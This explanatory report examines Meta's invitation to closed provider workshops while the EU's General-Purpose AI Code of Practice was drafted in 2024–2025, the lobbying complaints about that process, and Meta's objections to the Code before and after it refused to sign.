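# Meta's access to the provider-only workshops that helped draft the EU's AI Code of Practice

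## What were the provider-only workshops?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. It supplements the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on their drafts. The experts also met separately with the companies that make these models, in workshops closed to the other participants. Meta, the American company behind the Llama models, was invited to these workshops. In July 2025, it refused to sign the finished Code.

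### The law behind the Code

The AI Act calls such a company a "provider", meaning one that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that organised the drafting and now supervises providers, summarised their duties in its *Call for Expression of Interest*, which opened the process. Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider must keep technical documentation of its model and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give firms that build on the model the information they need to do so, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties but still need the copyright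 policy and the training summary.

That exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The law presumes such risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate other models it finds equally capable or influential. Under Article 55, the provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

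These duties are so broad that "assess and mitigate" might mean a short internal memo or months of testing by outsiders, and the Code was meant to settle which. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider that does not sign the Code still has all of these duties but loses the easy way to prove that it meets them. On the day the Code was published, the European Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means, in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). When it invited signatures, the Commission added that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they keep to the Code. In the first year, the AI Office would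 treat a signatory that had not yet put every commitment into practice as acting in good faith. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by its own methods that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Commission also wanted signatures. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, called the signatures of all major providers an important step in putting the Act into practice. But if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules itself.

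### Who may help to write a code

Article 56 of the Act, which covers the drawing-up of codes of practice, gives providers a different role from other interested parties. The AI Office may invite all providers, along with national authorities, to "participate in the drawing-up", while civil society organisations, industry, academia and other interested parties "may support the process". The law's explanatory preamble makes the same distinction. As reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 116*, it provides that the AI Office could invite all providers to take part and could consult civil society "where appropriate".

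So the Act allowed the AI Office to invite providers, and its wording gave the Office a reason to treat them as the primary participants. It required neither, and the paragraph on participation doesn't mention separate meetings, which were the AI Office's own choice. Another paragraph of the same article favours a broader approach. It requires the AI Office to aim for codes that take due account of the interests of all interested parties, "including affected persons" (quoted in Frank, 2025, *GPAI launch 2 August 2025*, a set of law-firm slides).

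### Ten months of drafting

On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act came into force, the AI Office opened a public consultation and invited applications to join the drafting. Applicants had until 25 August. Providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Campaign groups and rightsholders' associations had to show that they were present in the EU and represented a wider group of people with a stake in the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the consultation, which closed in September.

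The opening plenary met online on 30 September 2024. "Plenary" meant both such meetings and the whole body of participants, including providers. The body had four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every provider. The other three dealt with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should govern it internally.

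Chairs and Vice-Chairs led the groups and wrote the text. The AI Office chose them from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered. It did not pay them, and it required that they have no financial interest that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists 13 names, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

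That draft came out on 14 November 2024. The working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November, and participants sent 354 written submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December, with working group meetings from 13 to 17 January 2025 and 336 submissions. The Chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February, but it appeared only on 11 March. It contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The last working group meetings were scheduled for the week of 17 March, and written comments closed on 30 March.

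After that, the regular rounds of comment were over. The Act had called for the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it was published on 10 July, about ten weeks late and 23 days before the rules began to apply.

### How the provider workshops worked

The AI Office announced the provider workshops in the July 2024 call, before drafting of the Code began, so they cannot have been a concession to complaints about the drafts. It said it would invite providers to dedicated workshops with the Chairs and, where appropriate, the Vice-Chairs, to inform each drafting round, in addition to their part in the plenary. To get an invitation, a company had to declare in its application that it met the Act's definition of a provider and supply evidence. The same declaration entitled it to say at the closing plenary whether it expected to use the Code.

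Each time the Commission described the arrangement, it gave the same reason, that the Code is addressed mainly to providers. They would sign the Code, and their compliance would be measured against it.

The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) had set out the programme twelve days earlier. After an opening session, one part would cover systemic risk, the subject of three working groups, and another would cover transparency and copyright. The Chairs and Vice-Chairs would lead the discussion with guiding questions, which they might base on the providers' own consultation submissions from September. The Commission called the workshops "crucial" because they let providers talk directly with the Chairs and Vice-Chairs in each of the four drafting rounds. *AI model providers to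 begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice*, from the regulatory news service MLex, listed Meta Platforms, OpenAI and Google among the companies invited to the "closed-door" session, though an invitation does not prove that Meta attended.

This first meeting was especially important because no draft existed yet. When the text appeared in November, the European Commission named the public consultation and the provider workshop as its two sources in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Everyone could contribute to the consultation, but participants who were not providers only began discussing the Code in working groups on 18 November, when a draft already existed.

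The discussions ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. The rule is common in policy circles and helps company staff speak more freely than they could on the record. Under the rule, any record of the workshops can show that some providers objected to a measure, but not that Meta was one of them.

The AI Office nonetheless offered minutes in response to the worry about closed doors. In its July 2024 call, it promised to ensure transparency, "such as by" drawing up minutes and making them available to all plenary participants. The October announcement committed to minutes but said they would be "high-level" summaries of the discussion. In December, eight weeks after the first workshop, the European Commission wrote in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that the workshops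 on the first draft had produced minutes and that all plenary participants would receive them. Participants later told Corporate Europe Observatory, for *Coded for Privileged Access*, that they never received the minutes.

### How many there were

The Commission has published no complete list. Its announcements and a few outside reports allow a partial one.

| Date | Text under discussion | State of the record |
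|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | None yet | Commission confirmed that it took place |
| Between 14 November and 19 December 2024 | First draft | Commission confirmed it, without a date |
| Week of 20 January 2025 | Second draft | On the Commission's timetable |
| Week of 24 March 2025 | Third draft | On the Commission's timetable, as the fourth |
| 2 July 2025 | Final text, before publication | Press reports and a law firm's timeline |

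The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the timetable as it stood on 29 March 2025, with "Provider workshops" in the week of 20 January and "Fourth provider workshops" in the week of 24 March. The October meeting was the first, so the undated workshop on the first draft must have been the second and the January one the third. This matches the Commission's announcement in October that there would be four, one for each drafting round. The timetable was labelled "tentative", so the January and March dates are only planned dates, though there is no sign that the AI Office cancelled either workshop.

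The Commission wrote of "workshops" in the plural for the last three of the four rounds, which suggests that each of those rounds had several sessions, perhaps one per topic. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission gives the only official total, 40 workshops in the whole process, but does not say how many were for providers. If that figure includes the working group meetings, they would account for around 15, since the January round alone had five. Others were for different groups. In March 2025, the Chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for the downstream firms that build on the models.

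The meeting on 2 July was different from the earlier workshops. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice*, reported on 27 June that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be shown the final version of the Code. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*, reported from an internal document that the AI Office planned a workshop the following week, with an agenda that included the "benefits of signing the Code". Frank's slides, dated 8 July, list a provider workshop on 2 July and a joint closing event on 3 July. By these accounts the drafting was finished and the workshop was meant to win signatures, so it doesn't seem to have been a fifth chance to shape the text. Providers did, however, see the Code eight days before the public. Neither journalist named Meta among the invitees, and Meta's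 policy chief had already said in February that the company would not sign the Code as it then stood.

The record is thinnest between the end of March and July. STM's *EU AI Act’s Code of Practice and summary of training content*, an update from a publishers' association with a stake in the copyright chapter, describes the AI Office as dealing "bilaterally" with model providers to secure their support before it had disclosed the key copyright measures. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that a small set of leading US companies had had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Both were well placed to hear of such meetings, since Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year and Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a think tank. But their article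 is an opinion piece that neither dates the meetings nor names the companies. Such one-to-one meetings were not provider workshops, and the AI Office's promise of minutes did not cover them.

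## Was Meta's access privileged?

Meta's access was privileged in the sense that the AI Office invited it to discuss the Code with the drafters in meetings that most participants could not attend, though about 30 other organisations seem to have had the same invitation. It is harder to say whether the access was also unfair. The AI Office had a reasonable case for meeting the companies separately, but a much weaker case for the timing of the meetings and the missing minutes.

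### The investigation of April 2025

The charge of privileged access comes mainly from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, and its German partner LobbyControl. They published a joint investigation on 30 April 2025, after the comment rounds had ended, while the Chairs were writing the final text. The groups interviewed insiders and analysed lobby papers, some of them confidential. They concluded that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early in the process and had used them to weaken the Code.

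According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 15 US companies were invited to the provider workshops, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up nearly half of the invitation list, so it must have had a little over 30 names. European developers such as Mistral AI of France and Silo AI of Finland were also invited.

The groups called this a "reported list", which suggests they took it from earlier press coverage. MLex had named Meta among the companies invited to the first workshop, so the two accounts may share a source. Still, the Commission did not dispute the list in its published reply to the investigation.

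Neither account shows that Meta attended the workshops, and the Chatham House rule barred participants from revealing who else was there. Meta lobbied hard against the drafts, so it probably attended meetings with the drafters, but this is only a guess.

The investigation is much better evidence about the open meetings than about the closed ones. Two of its main witnesses spoke on the record about meetings they had followed themselves: Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, and Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council. None of the people it names worked for a model provider. The Council endorsed the investigation on the day it came out, in a statement whose title called the procedures "flawed and AI-industry favoring" (*EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures*, 2025). The statement confirms how one participant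 felt about the process, but it isn't a second investigation.

### Two kinds of access

The provider workshops were direct conversations with the drafters, but participants told the two campaign groups that the working groups and plenaries were more like webinars. Participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool for audience questions, and could vote for one another's. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Van der Geest said they could respond to other speakers only with emojis.

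The European Commission gave a more generous description on its web page about the Code, where it wrote that participants could comment during each working group meeting or in writing within two weeks. The investigation mentions speaking slots for which participants could apply, which partly reconciles the two accounts. Some people outside the companies probably did speak, but they had to ask in advance, and the deadline for asking sometimes passed before they had seen the draft they wanted to discuss. A person with a prepared slot also can't easily respond to what somebody else has just said.

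Participants outside the companies had trouble organising as well. Pfister Fetz asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up to find possible allies. The delayed third draft arrived without warning, and the deadlines for comment were short. Pfister Fetz's organisation called the procedure "rushed" and "highly inappropriate" in a private complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.

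Short deadlines applied to everyone, but they hurt small organisations more. Many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the whole process, while a source at a non-profit said that the big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. The AI Office did not create that difference in staffing. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, also reports that people who otherwise praised the process as inclusive found the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers.

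The biggest difference was timing. Providers had their first workshop before any draft existed. Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them to expect only minor changes at that stage. If so, the providers' workshop on the third draft also came too late for major changes, but providers had already had three earlier workshops.

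### The replies

The two groups asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but had received no answer when they published. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier later told the press that "No one received any ‘structural favouring’" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

Regnier's statement is hard to accept as it stands. Everyone could use the public consultation, the plenary, the working groups and the written comment rounds, but the Commission had itself announced the workshops as an addition for providers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also treated them as a separate source of feedback, saying that the next draft would draw on an online survey, the provider workshops and the working group meetings. Providers could use all three,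 while other participants could use only the survey and the working groups. Regnier denied this difference, although the Commission could have defended it.

According to the investigation, Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right about the numbers, since about 350 of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office had approved were not on the provider list. In meetings where participants voted on which questions the Chairs would answer, the others could outvote the companies every time.

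But the 13 Chairs and Vice-Chairs decided what went into the drafts, and the plenary did not vote on the Code. Influence therefore depended on persuading the Chairs and Vice-Chairs, and a company with regular access to them did not need a majority in the plenary. Google's complaint works better as an argument for having some provider workshops than as evidence that the companies were at a disadvantage overall.

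Jimmy Farrell, who works at the European think tank Pour Demain, told the investigators that the format "could be seen as a compromise", because the AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not oblige it to do, and had given model providers direct access. Farrell is right about the law. A process with no outside participants would probably have been legal, and much worse for the groups that complained. That is a good reason to credit the AI Office for the plenary, but it doesn't explain why the companies' meetings had to come first.

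### Ordinary practice or unfair advantage?

Regulators often consult the companies they are about to regulate, and for good reason. The drafters needed to know, for instance, how long a safety evaluation takes and what records a company keeps of its training data. Company staff can answer these questions better in a small meeting than in a call with hundreds of people.

Separate meetings are fairly ordinary at the Commission, as are disputes about their openness. It also holds selective consultations in other fields, under names such as "implementation dialogues" and "reality checks", and these have led to complaints too. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions, published several entries in 2026 on how the Commission runs such consultations and whether they meet transparency requirements (*Search inquiries*).

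This defence justifies holding provider workshops, but not their timing. The AI Office could have held a civil society workshop in October 2024, in the same week as the first provider workshop. The drafters were still deciding which risks to cover and how to divide up the Code, whereas people who comment on a finished draft have to argue against choices already made. The written consultation was open to everyone, but participants could not answer the drafters' questions or find out which of their points the drafters found unconvincing.

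The secrecy is easier to defend, since the Chatham House rule still allowed the AI Office to circulate its promised summary of the arguments.

A later code shows that a more open format was possible. In November 2025 the Commission began work on a code for labelling AI-generated content, and its first three workshops brought companies, civil society and researchers together. The Commission then put the minutes and a list of participants online in *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). The comparison is imperfect because labelling duties also fall on people who publish deepfakes, so model developers were not the obvious main audience. But publishing minutes would have been just as easy for the general-purpose AI code.

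### What happened to the minutes

The missing minutes may be the most serious part of the complaint. A writers' organisation could have learned from them that companies considered a copyright measure unworkable, and sent the drafters a reply. Instead, it had to guess which objections to answer. Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for their absence, since the companies were speaking in front of about 30 other organisations, many of them competitors.

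The evidence that the AI Office never distributed the minutes comes from the investigation's unnamed sources and covers only the period up to April 2025. The minutes do seem to exist, however. In December 2025, a researcher studying participation in the drafting asked the Commission for documents about the process. The Commission missed its extended deadline and replied on 10 February 2026, listing the types of document it held and proposing to limit the request to 15 documents.

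The researcher objected that EU law contained no such limit but narrowed the request. It now included five sets of workshop minutes, and the researcher offered to give up the participant lists if that was necessary to get the minutes. Five provider meetings can be dated at least roughly, but the matching number could be a coincidence because the request did not specify which workshops the minutes covered. The Commission later sent three replies with 17 attachments in total. Its covering messages do not describe the attachments, so they don't show whether it released the minutes.

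In an earlier case on the tobacco industry, the Ombudsman found maladministration partly because the Commission had failed to keep and make available minutes of meetings with lobbyists. That case rested on a World Health Organization convention with special rules for tobacco, and AI companies have no equivalent. The technical standards that will support other parts of the AI Act are a closer parallel. In September 2025 the current Ombudsman, Anjinho (2025), questioned the Commission about its role in monitoring how those standards were being developed. In November 2026 she asked it to make that work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request does not cover the Code.

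### The complaint about the consultants

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took one complaint about the Code to the Ombudsman, which concerned the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting, not the workshops. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups would file it on 4 June 2025. The groups said that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

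The groups argued that two of the contractors, Wavestone and Intellera, had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI tools, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Meta had a weaker link to the contractors, as a corporate member of the third, the Centre for European Policy Studies. The other large technology companies were also members. Insiders said that the contractors prepared meetings and summarised written comments, which gave them some influence over what reached the drafters. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The Ombudsman's lobbying cases up to October 2026 include no decision on the complaint.

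### Meetings outside the workshops

The most specific evidence of Meta's access is a record of a meeting separate from the provider workshops. Alexander Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, co-chaired the working group on transparency and copyright and was responsible for the copyright rules. The university's published log of his meetings about the Code, *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, records an online meeting with Meta on 28 January 2025. Unlike the invitation list, this shows that Meta did speak to one of the people writing the text.

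Besides Meta, Peukert discussed the second draft with OpenAI, Adobe, Amazon, Microsoft and Midjourney between mid-January and late February. In the same weeks he met the photo agency Getty Images, the German press agency dpa, a society of copyright scholars and Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge. Technology companies had more of these meetings, but the other side of the copyright dispute could get them too. The meetings are easier to defend than the provider workshops for that reason, and because anyone can look them up.

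Peukert kept talking to outside groups, not only AI companies, after written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March. He spoke with OpenAI on 15 April and dpa on 17 April, and met the publishers' association STM on 21 May.

In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati made the more serious charge that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They did not include Meta among those companies. They mentioned Meta only for its February announcement that it would not sign, which they took as proof that signatures had little to do with what the Code said. They thought the Commission's eagerness for signatures had let companies put pressure on it. By that reasoning, officials might have tried harder to persuade Meta, or they might have given up on it.

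Peukert's log cannot settle the charge, because it covers only one of the 13 drafters and none of the AI Office's own meetings. The only discussions of the "final version" in the log were with the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland, in the last week of June. The entry for Meta gives only the subject of the conversation, the second draft. Meta attacked that draft in a confidential lobby paper in early 2025.

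## What did Meta ask for before it refused to sign?

Meta complained about the Code in early 2025. By May, while the Chairs were still writing the final text, it was asking the German government for a pause of at least two years in the AI Act itself. It refused to sign the Code two months later. Nobody has published what Meta said in the provider workshops, if it attended them. The evidence for its position comes from one confidential paper that campaigners saw, some public remarks, and several papers in a German lobby register.

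### What is on record

The known record of Meta's requests begins in January 2025, and nothing from the company in 2024 seems to be public. In September 2024, the European Commission wrote that providers had answered its consultation, but it named none of them. Any comments Meta made on the first draft, of November 2024, also appear not to be public. Meta may well have both answered the consultation and commented on the draft.

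| Date | Item | Who received it | Was it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Paper on the second draft | Unknown | No; campaigners quoted it in April 2025 |
| 28 January 2025 | Online meeting on the second draft | Alexander Peukert, co-chair for copyright | The meeting is listed, but not what Meta said |
| 4 February 2025 | Interview with Meta's policy chief | Audience at a Meta event in Brussels | Yes, by live stream |
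| Between April and July 2025 | Interview with a Meta policy manager | Listeners of a law firm's podcast | Yes |
| 19 May 2025 | Paper asking for a pause in the AI Act | German digital ministry, then members of the Bundestag (23 May) and the economy ministry (13 June) | Yes, in the lobby register |
| 18 July 2025 | Refusal to sign | Readers of LinkedIn | Yes |
| 5 September 2025 | Paper criticising the final Code | German economy ministry | Yes, in the lobby register |
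| 15 September 2025 | Paper on simplifying digital laws | German digital ministry | Yes, in the lobby register |
| 14 October 2025 | Submission on simplifying digital laws | European Commission, then members of the Bundestag (20 October) and the digital ministry (21 October) | Yes, in the lobby register |

### The attack on the second draft

Corporate Europe Observatory quoted only a few words of the confidential paper, in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and warned that it seriously threatened innovation in Europe. The full text does not seem to be public, and the Observatory did not say who received it. Google and Microsoft sent confidential papers to EU member states, so Meta may have done the same. The quoted words show how strongly Meta objected, but not what it wanted the drafters to delete or rewrite. No other known paper by Meta is mainly about a draft, so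 this is a serious gap.

Joel Kaplan's public remarks give a small part of the answer. Kaplan had just replaced Nick Clegg as Meta's global policy chief when he spoke at the company's EU Innovation Day in Brussels on 4 February, a week after Meta's call with Peukert. Stieffatre (2025), in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Kaplan had called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it added "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models".

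Meta lets other companies download its Llama models and build on them. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch how customers use it and block their access, but Meta has much less control once someone downloads a copy. Kaplan therefore had a plausible point about open models, although he doesn't name the measures he meant in any of the reports. His other complaint, that the Code went beyond the AI Act, was already common in the industry. Eight digital trade associations had told the Commission much the same in early January, according to Stieffatre.

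Accounts differ on whether Kaplan ruled out signing. Stieffatre wrote that Meta had declared its opposition to signing the future Code, which sounds final. But Kroet (2025), in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, quoted him as saying "as it stands today, Meta wouldn't sign up to the current draft". Kroet's article is better evidence because it quotes Kaplan directly, while Stieffatre relied on another outlet's report. Corporate Europe Observatory also understood him to mean that Meta would not sign without significant changes. Meta's own summary of the interview, *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025), does not mention the Code.

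Meta's refusal in February was conditional. The third draft was due later that month, and Meta's threat not to sign gave the drafters a reason to change it.

### Complaints about being heard

Meta also complained about the drafting process in the spring. Ania Helseth, a Meta policy manager who works on EU rules for AI, told *HL Influencers*, a podcast by the law firm Hogan Lovells, that the drafting involved many players besides AI companies and that getting heard was "increasingly challenging". The recording is undated, but it mentions a Commission plan from April 2025, and Helseth was still waiting for the final draft.

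This is weak evidence that Meta lacked access. Helseth was speaking for an interested party and did not mention the provider workshops, which most of those other players did not have access to. But it suggests that Meta was not getting what it wanted from the process. She made a better point when she said that many people were helping to write rules that only the AI companies would have to follow.

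Helseth declined to give Meta's position on the Code before the final draft appeared. But she said the Commission should pause the AI Act, and only then discuss whether general-purpose models needed legislation, self-regulation or something in between.

### From the Code to the law

Meta made the same demand on 19 May 2025 in a two-page paper for Germany's digital ministry, titled "Why Europe needs to 'Stop the Clock' and rethink the AI Act". "Stop the clock" was the slogan of companies and governments that wanted to pause the Act. The German parliament's public lobbying register, the Lobbyregister (2026), contains the full text under Meta's subsidiary Facebook Germany.

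Pausing the Act requires a change in the law, which national governments must approve together with the European Parliament. The largest member state was therefore an obvious place to ask for a pause, even though the ministry was not writing the Code.

Meta began by arguing that lawmakers had made a basic mistake when they expanded the Act from risky uses of AI, such as in hiring, to the underlying models, whatever people used them for. It said they had done so without scientific evidence of new risks or international agreement on how to define and test for such risks. It also argued that the harms lawmakers feared had not occurred, that the United States, Britain, Japan and others had chosen a lighter approach, and that Europe had bigger problems, with only 14% of its companies using AI.

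Meta treated the Code's problems as a symptom of faults in the Act. It wrote that these problems were so "profound" that the Code was heavily delayed and would not be ready in time for companies to prepare for 2 August, and that the Act's faults "cannot be resolved by fixing the shortcomings of the current draft". Meta asked the Commission for a pause of at least two years, until it was clear "whether and how" regulation would serve Europe's competitiveness. It did not propose changes to individual measures in the Code.

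The complaint about timing was fair, because the duties were due to apply in less than eleven weeks and companies still had no finished Code to prepare with. But a delay of a few months would have solved that problem, and Meta wanted much more. The word "whether" also meant that the pause could end with no rules for models.

The rest of the argument is less convincing. The lack of large-scale harm up to then is weak evidence against rules meant partly for future, more capable models. Meta also cited a survey in which only 20% of European founders expected the Act to have a positive impact. The survey shows that the law was unpopular with founders, but not whether it would reduce risks.

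### Could any draft have won Meta's signature?

The drafters could have met Kaplan's February request, because they could remove measures that went beyond the Act. But they had no power to remove the duties in the Act itself, such as assessing systemic risk or having a copyright policy, and a code that ignored those duties could hardly have passed as adequate. If Meta's main objection by May was that Europe regulated models at all, no draft could have met it.

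The May paper doesn't prove that Meta had given up on the Code. Companies often campaign against a law while negotiating its details, and a pause may have been Meta's first choice and a lighter Code its second. On 11 July, the day after the Code was published, Meta had not yet decided whether to sign and wanted to study the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. That is only slight evidence that Meta was undecided, since a company that had already made up its mind might well have said the same.

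By May, Meta had probably become unlikely to sign. Further concessions in the Code might have removed some of its objections, but they would not have given it the pause it was now asking for.

### The refusal of 18 July

Meta announced that it would not sign eight days after the Code came out, before the member states had approved the text. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quoted Kaplan as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said that this over-reach would "throttle" the development of the most advanced models in Europe and "stunt" European companies that wanted to build on them.

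In support, Kaplan noted that 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, had signed a letter earlier in July calling on the Commission to stop the clock, according to the fuller text carried by the investor news site TipRanks.

Most of this was familiar. Meta had been saying since February that the Code went beyond the Act, and the letter made the same demand as Meta's own paper of May. The statement no longer mentioned open-source models, which had been prominent in February, although its point about European companies building on models is related. Kaplan also no longer said what would have to change before Meta could sign, and he did not name any measure that Meta found unacceptable.

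Meta could also have signed only part of the Code, as xAI did. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that Meta refused even after the Commission had clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. If copyright had been Meta's main problem, it could have left out that chapter and signed the others. It could also have withdrawn later, since the Commission allows signatories to do so at any time.

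This makes it hard to explain the refusal only by Meta's objections to particular measures. Meta was asking governments to suspend the underlying law, so signing even part of the code would have been awkward. That may be part of why it refused, but Meta has not said so.

### Companies with the same access that signed

Unlike Meta, several companies on the reported invitation list for the provider workshops signed the code or said they would. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. By the time Meta refused, OpenAI and Anthropic had said they would sign, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice*. Mistral had too, according to MLex.

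In February, Google executive Kent Walker called the Code a "step in the wrong direction", according to Nover in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. Google signed anyway, so Meta's harsh words that month did not make a refusal inevitable. Meta's open-source business doesn't fully explain the decision either, because Mistral also publishes open models.

### The objections Meta spelled out later

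Meta detailed its objections to the final Code in a three-page paper for Germany's economy ministry on 5 September 2025, seven weeks after refusing to sign.

One was about open models. Meta read the Code as requiring providers to assess and reduce the risks of systems that other people build on their models. It said this was not feasible for Llama, which people had downloaded more than a billion times. This objection is the clearest known version of the point Kaplan made in February.

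Meta also objected to the Code's provisions on outside testing. It wrote that the Act deliberately does not require third-party tests before a model's release, whereas the Code requires access for external researchers and evaluators, including to unreleased versions that may have fewer safeguards. Meta saw this access as a security risk. The risk is real, but outside evaluators also check a company's claims about its model, and a provider can limit who gets access and under what conditions.

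On copyright, Meta objected to vague duties to respect other machine-readable signals that rightsholders use to opt out of AI training. It also complained that firm obligations had replaced "best efforts", and that providers would have to notify rightsholders automatically about their web crawlers, the programs that collect training data.

The drafters could have changed all of these measures without amending the Act. The paper is therefore the best evidence that the Code's content mattered to Meta, and it weakens the view that the company would have rejected any text. But Meta wrote the paper after the decision, so the list may partly be a justification for it. Much of the paper is about other documents, including the Commission's guidelines for providers and its template for summarising training data.

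Ten days later, Meta again asked the digital ministry for a moratorium on enforcement. It also proposed that the ministry hold regular roundtables with industry.

Meta went further on 14 October, in response to the Commission's request for evidence for its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. In a 31-page submission that also covered privacy and cybersecurity, Meta asked the Commission to pause the AI Act and delete the whole chapter on general-purpose models, which contains all the duties the Code explains. Meta wrote that neither guidance nor any "band-aid" reform could cure the chapter's problems.

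In part of the submission, Meta objected on technical grounds to the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 floating-point operations. It argued that computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a huge model built for translation might be nearly harmless, while a small one trained for influence operations could do real damage. Developers also struggle to count the operations precisely, and the Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. Meta added that newer designs, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, reason about as well as leading models at a fraction of the training cost.

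These are good reasons to treat the threshold as a rough first filter. The Act already partly does this by allowing exceptions in both directions. Meta's examples are a stronger argument for a better threshold than for having no rules for models.

Meta also wrote that signatories of the Code, as well as companies outside it, had criticised the law's rules for models. If so, other companies disliked the law but signed anyway, so opposition to the law cannot fully explain Meta's refusal either.

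### What refusing means for Meta

Because Meta did not sign the Code, it has to prove its compliance with the AI Act in its own way. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on signing that providers that don't sign must report their measures to the AI Office and show how these satisfy the Act. It suggests a "gap analysis" comparing a provider's measures with those in the Code, so Meta may still end up using the Code as a benchmark.

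The Commission warns that providers outside the Code, such as Meta, may also receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. These requests can continue for as long as a model is in use and can cover later changes to it.

Meta did not get its pause for general-purpose models, but it kept asking. Its German subsidiary sent the digital ministry two more papers under the same registered demand, on 3 February and 26 March 2026, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025), an entry on changes to the AI Act. On 29 June 2026, the register still listed that demand and a separate one for the Commission to revise the Code, which appears in Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025).

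There is no evidence that Meta has signed the Code since then, so it probably still had not signed in late 2026. Meta could still sign, because the Commission set no deadline.

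## Did the access change the Code?

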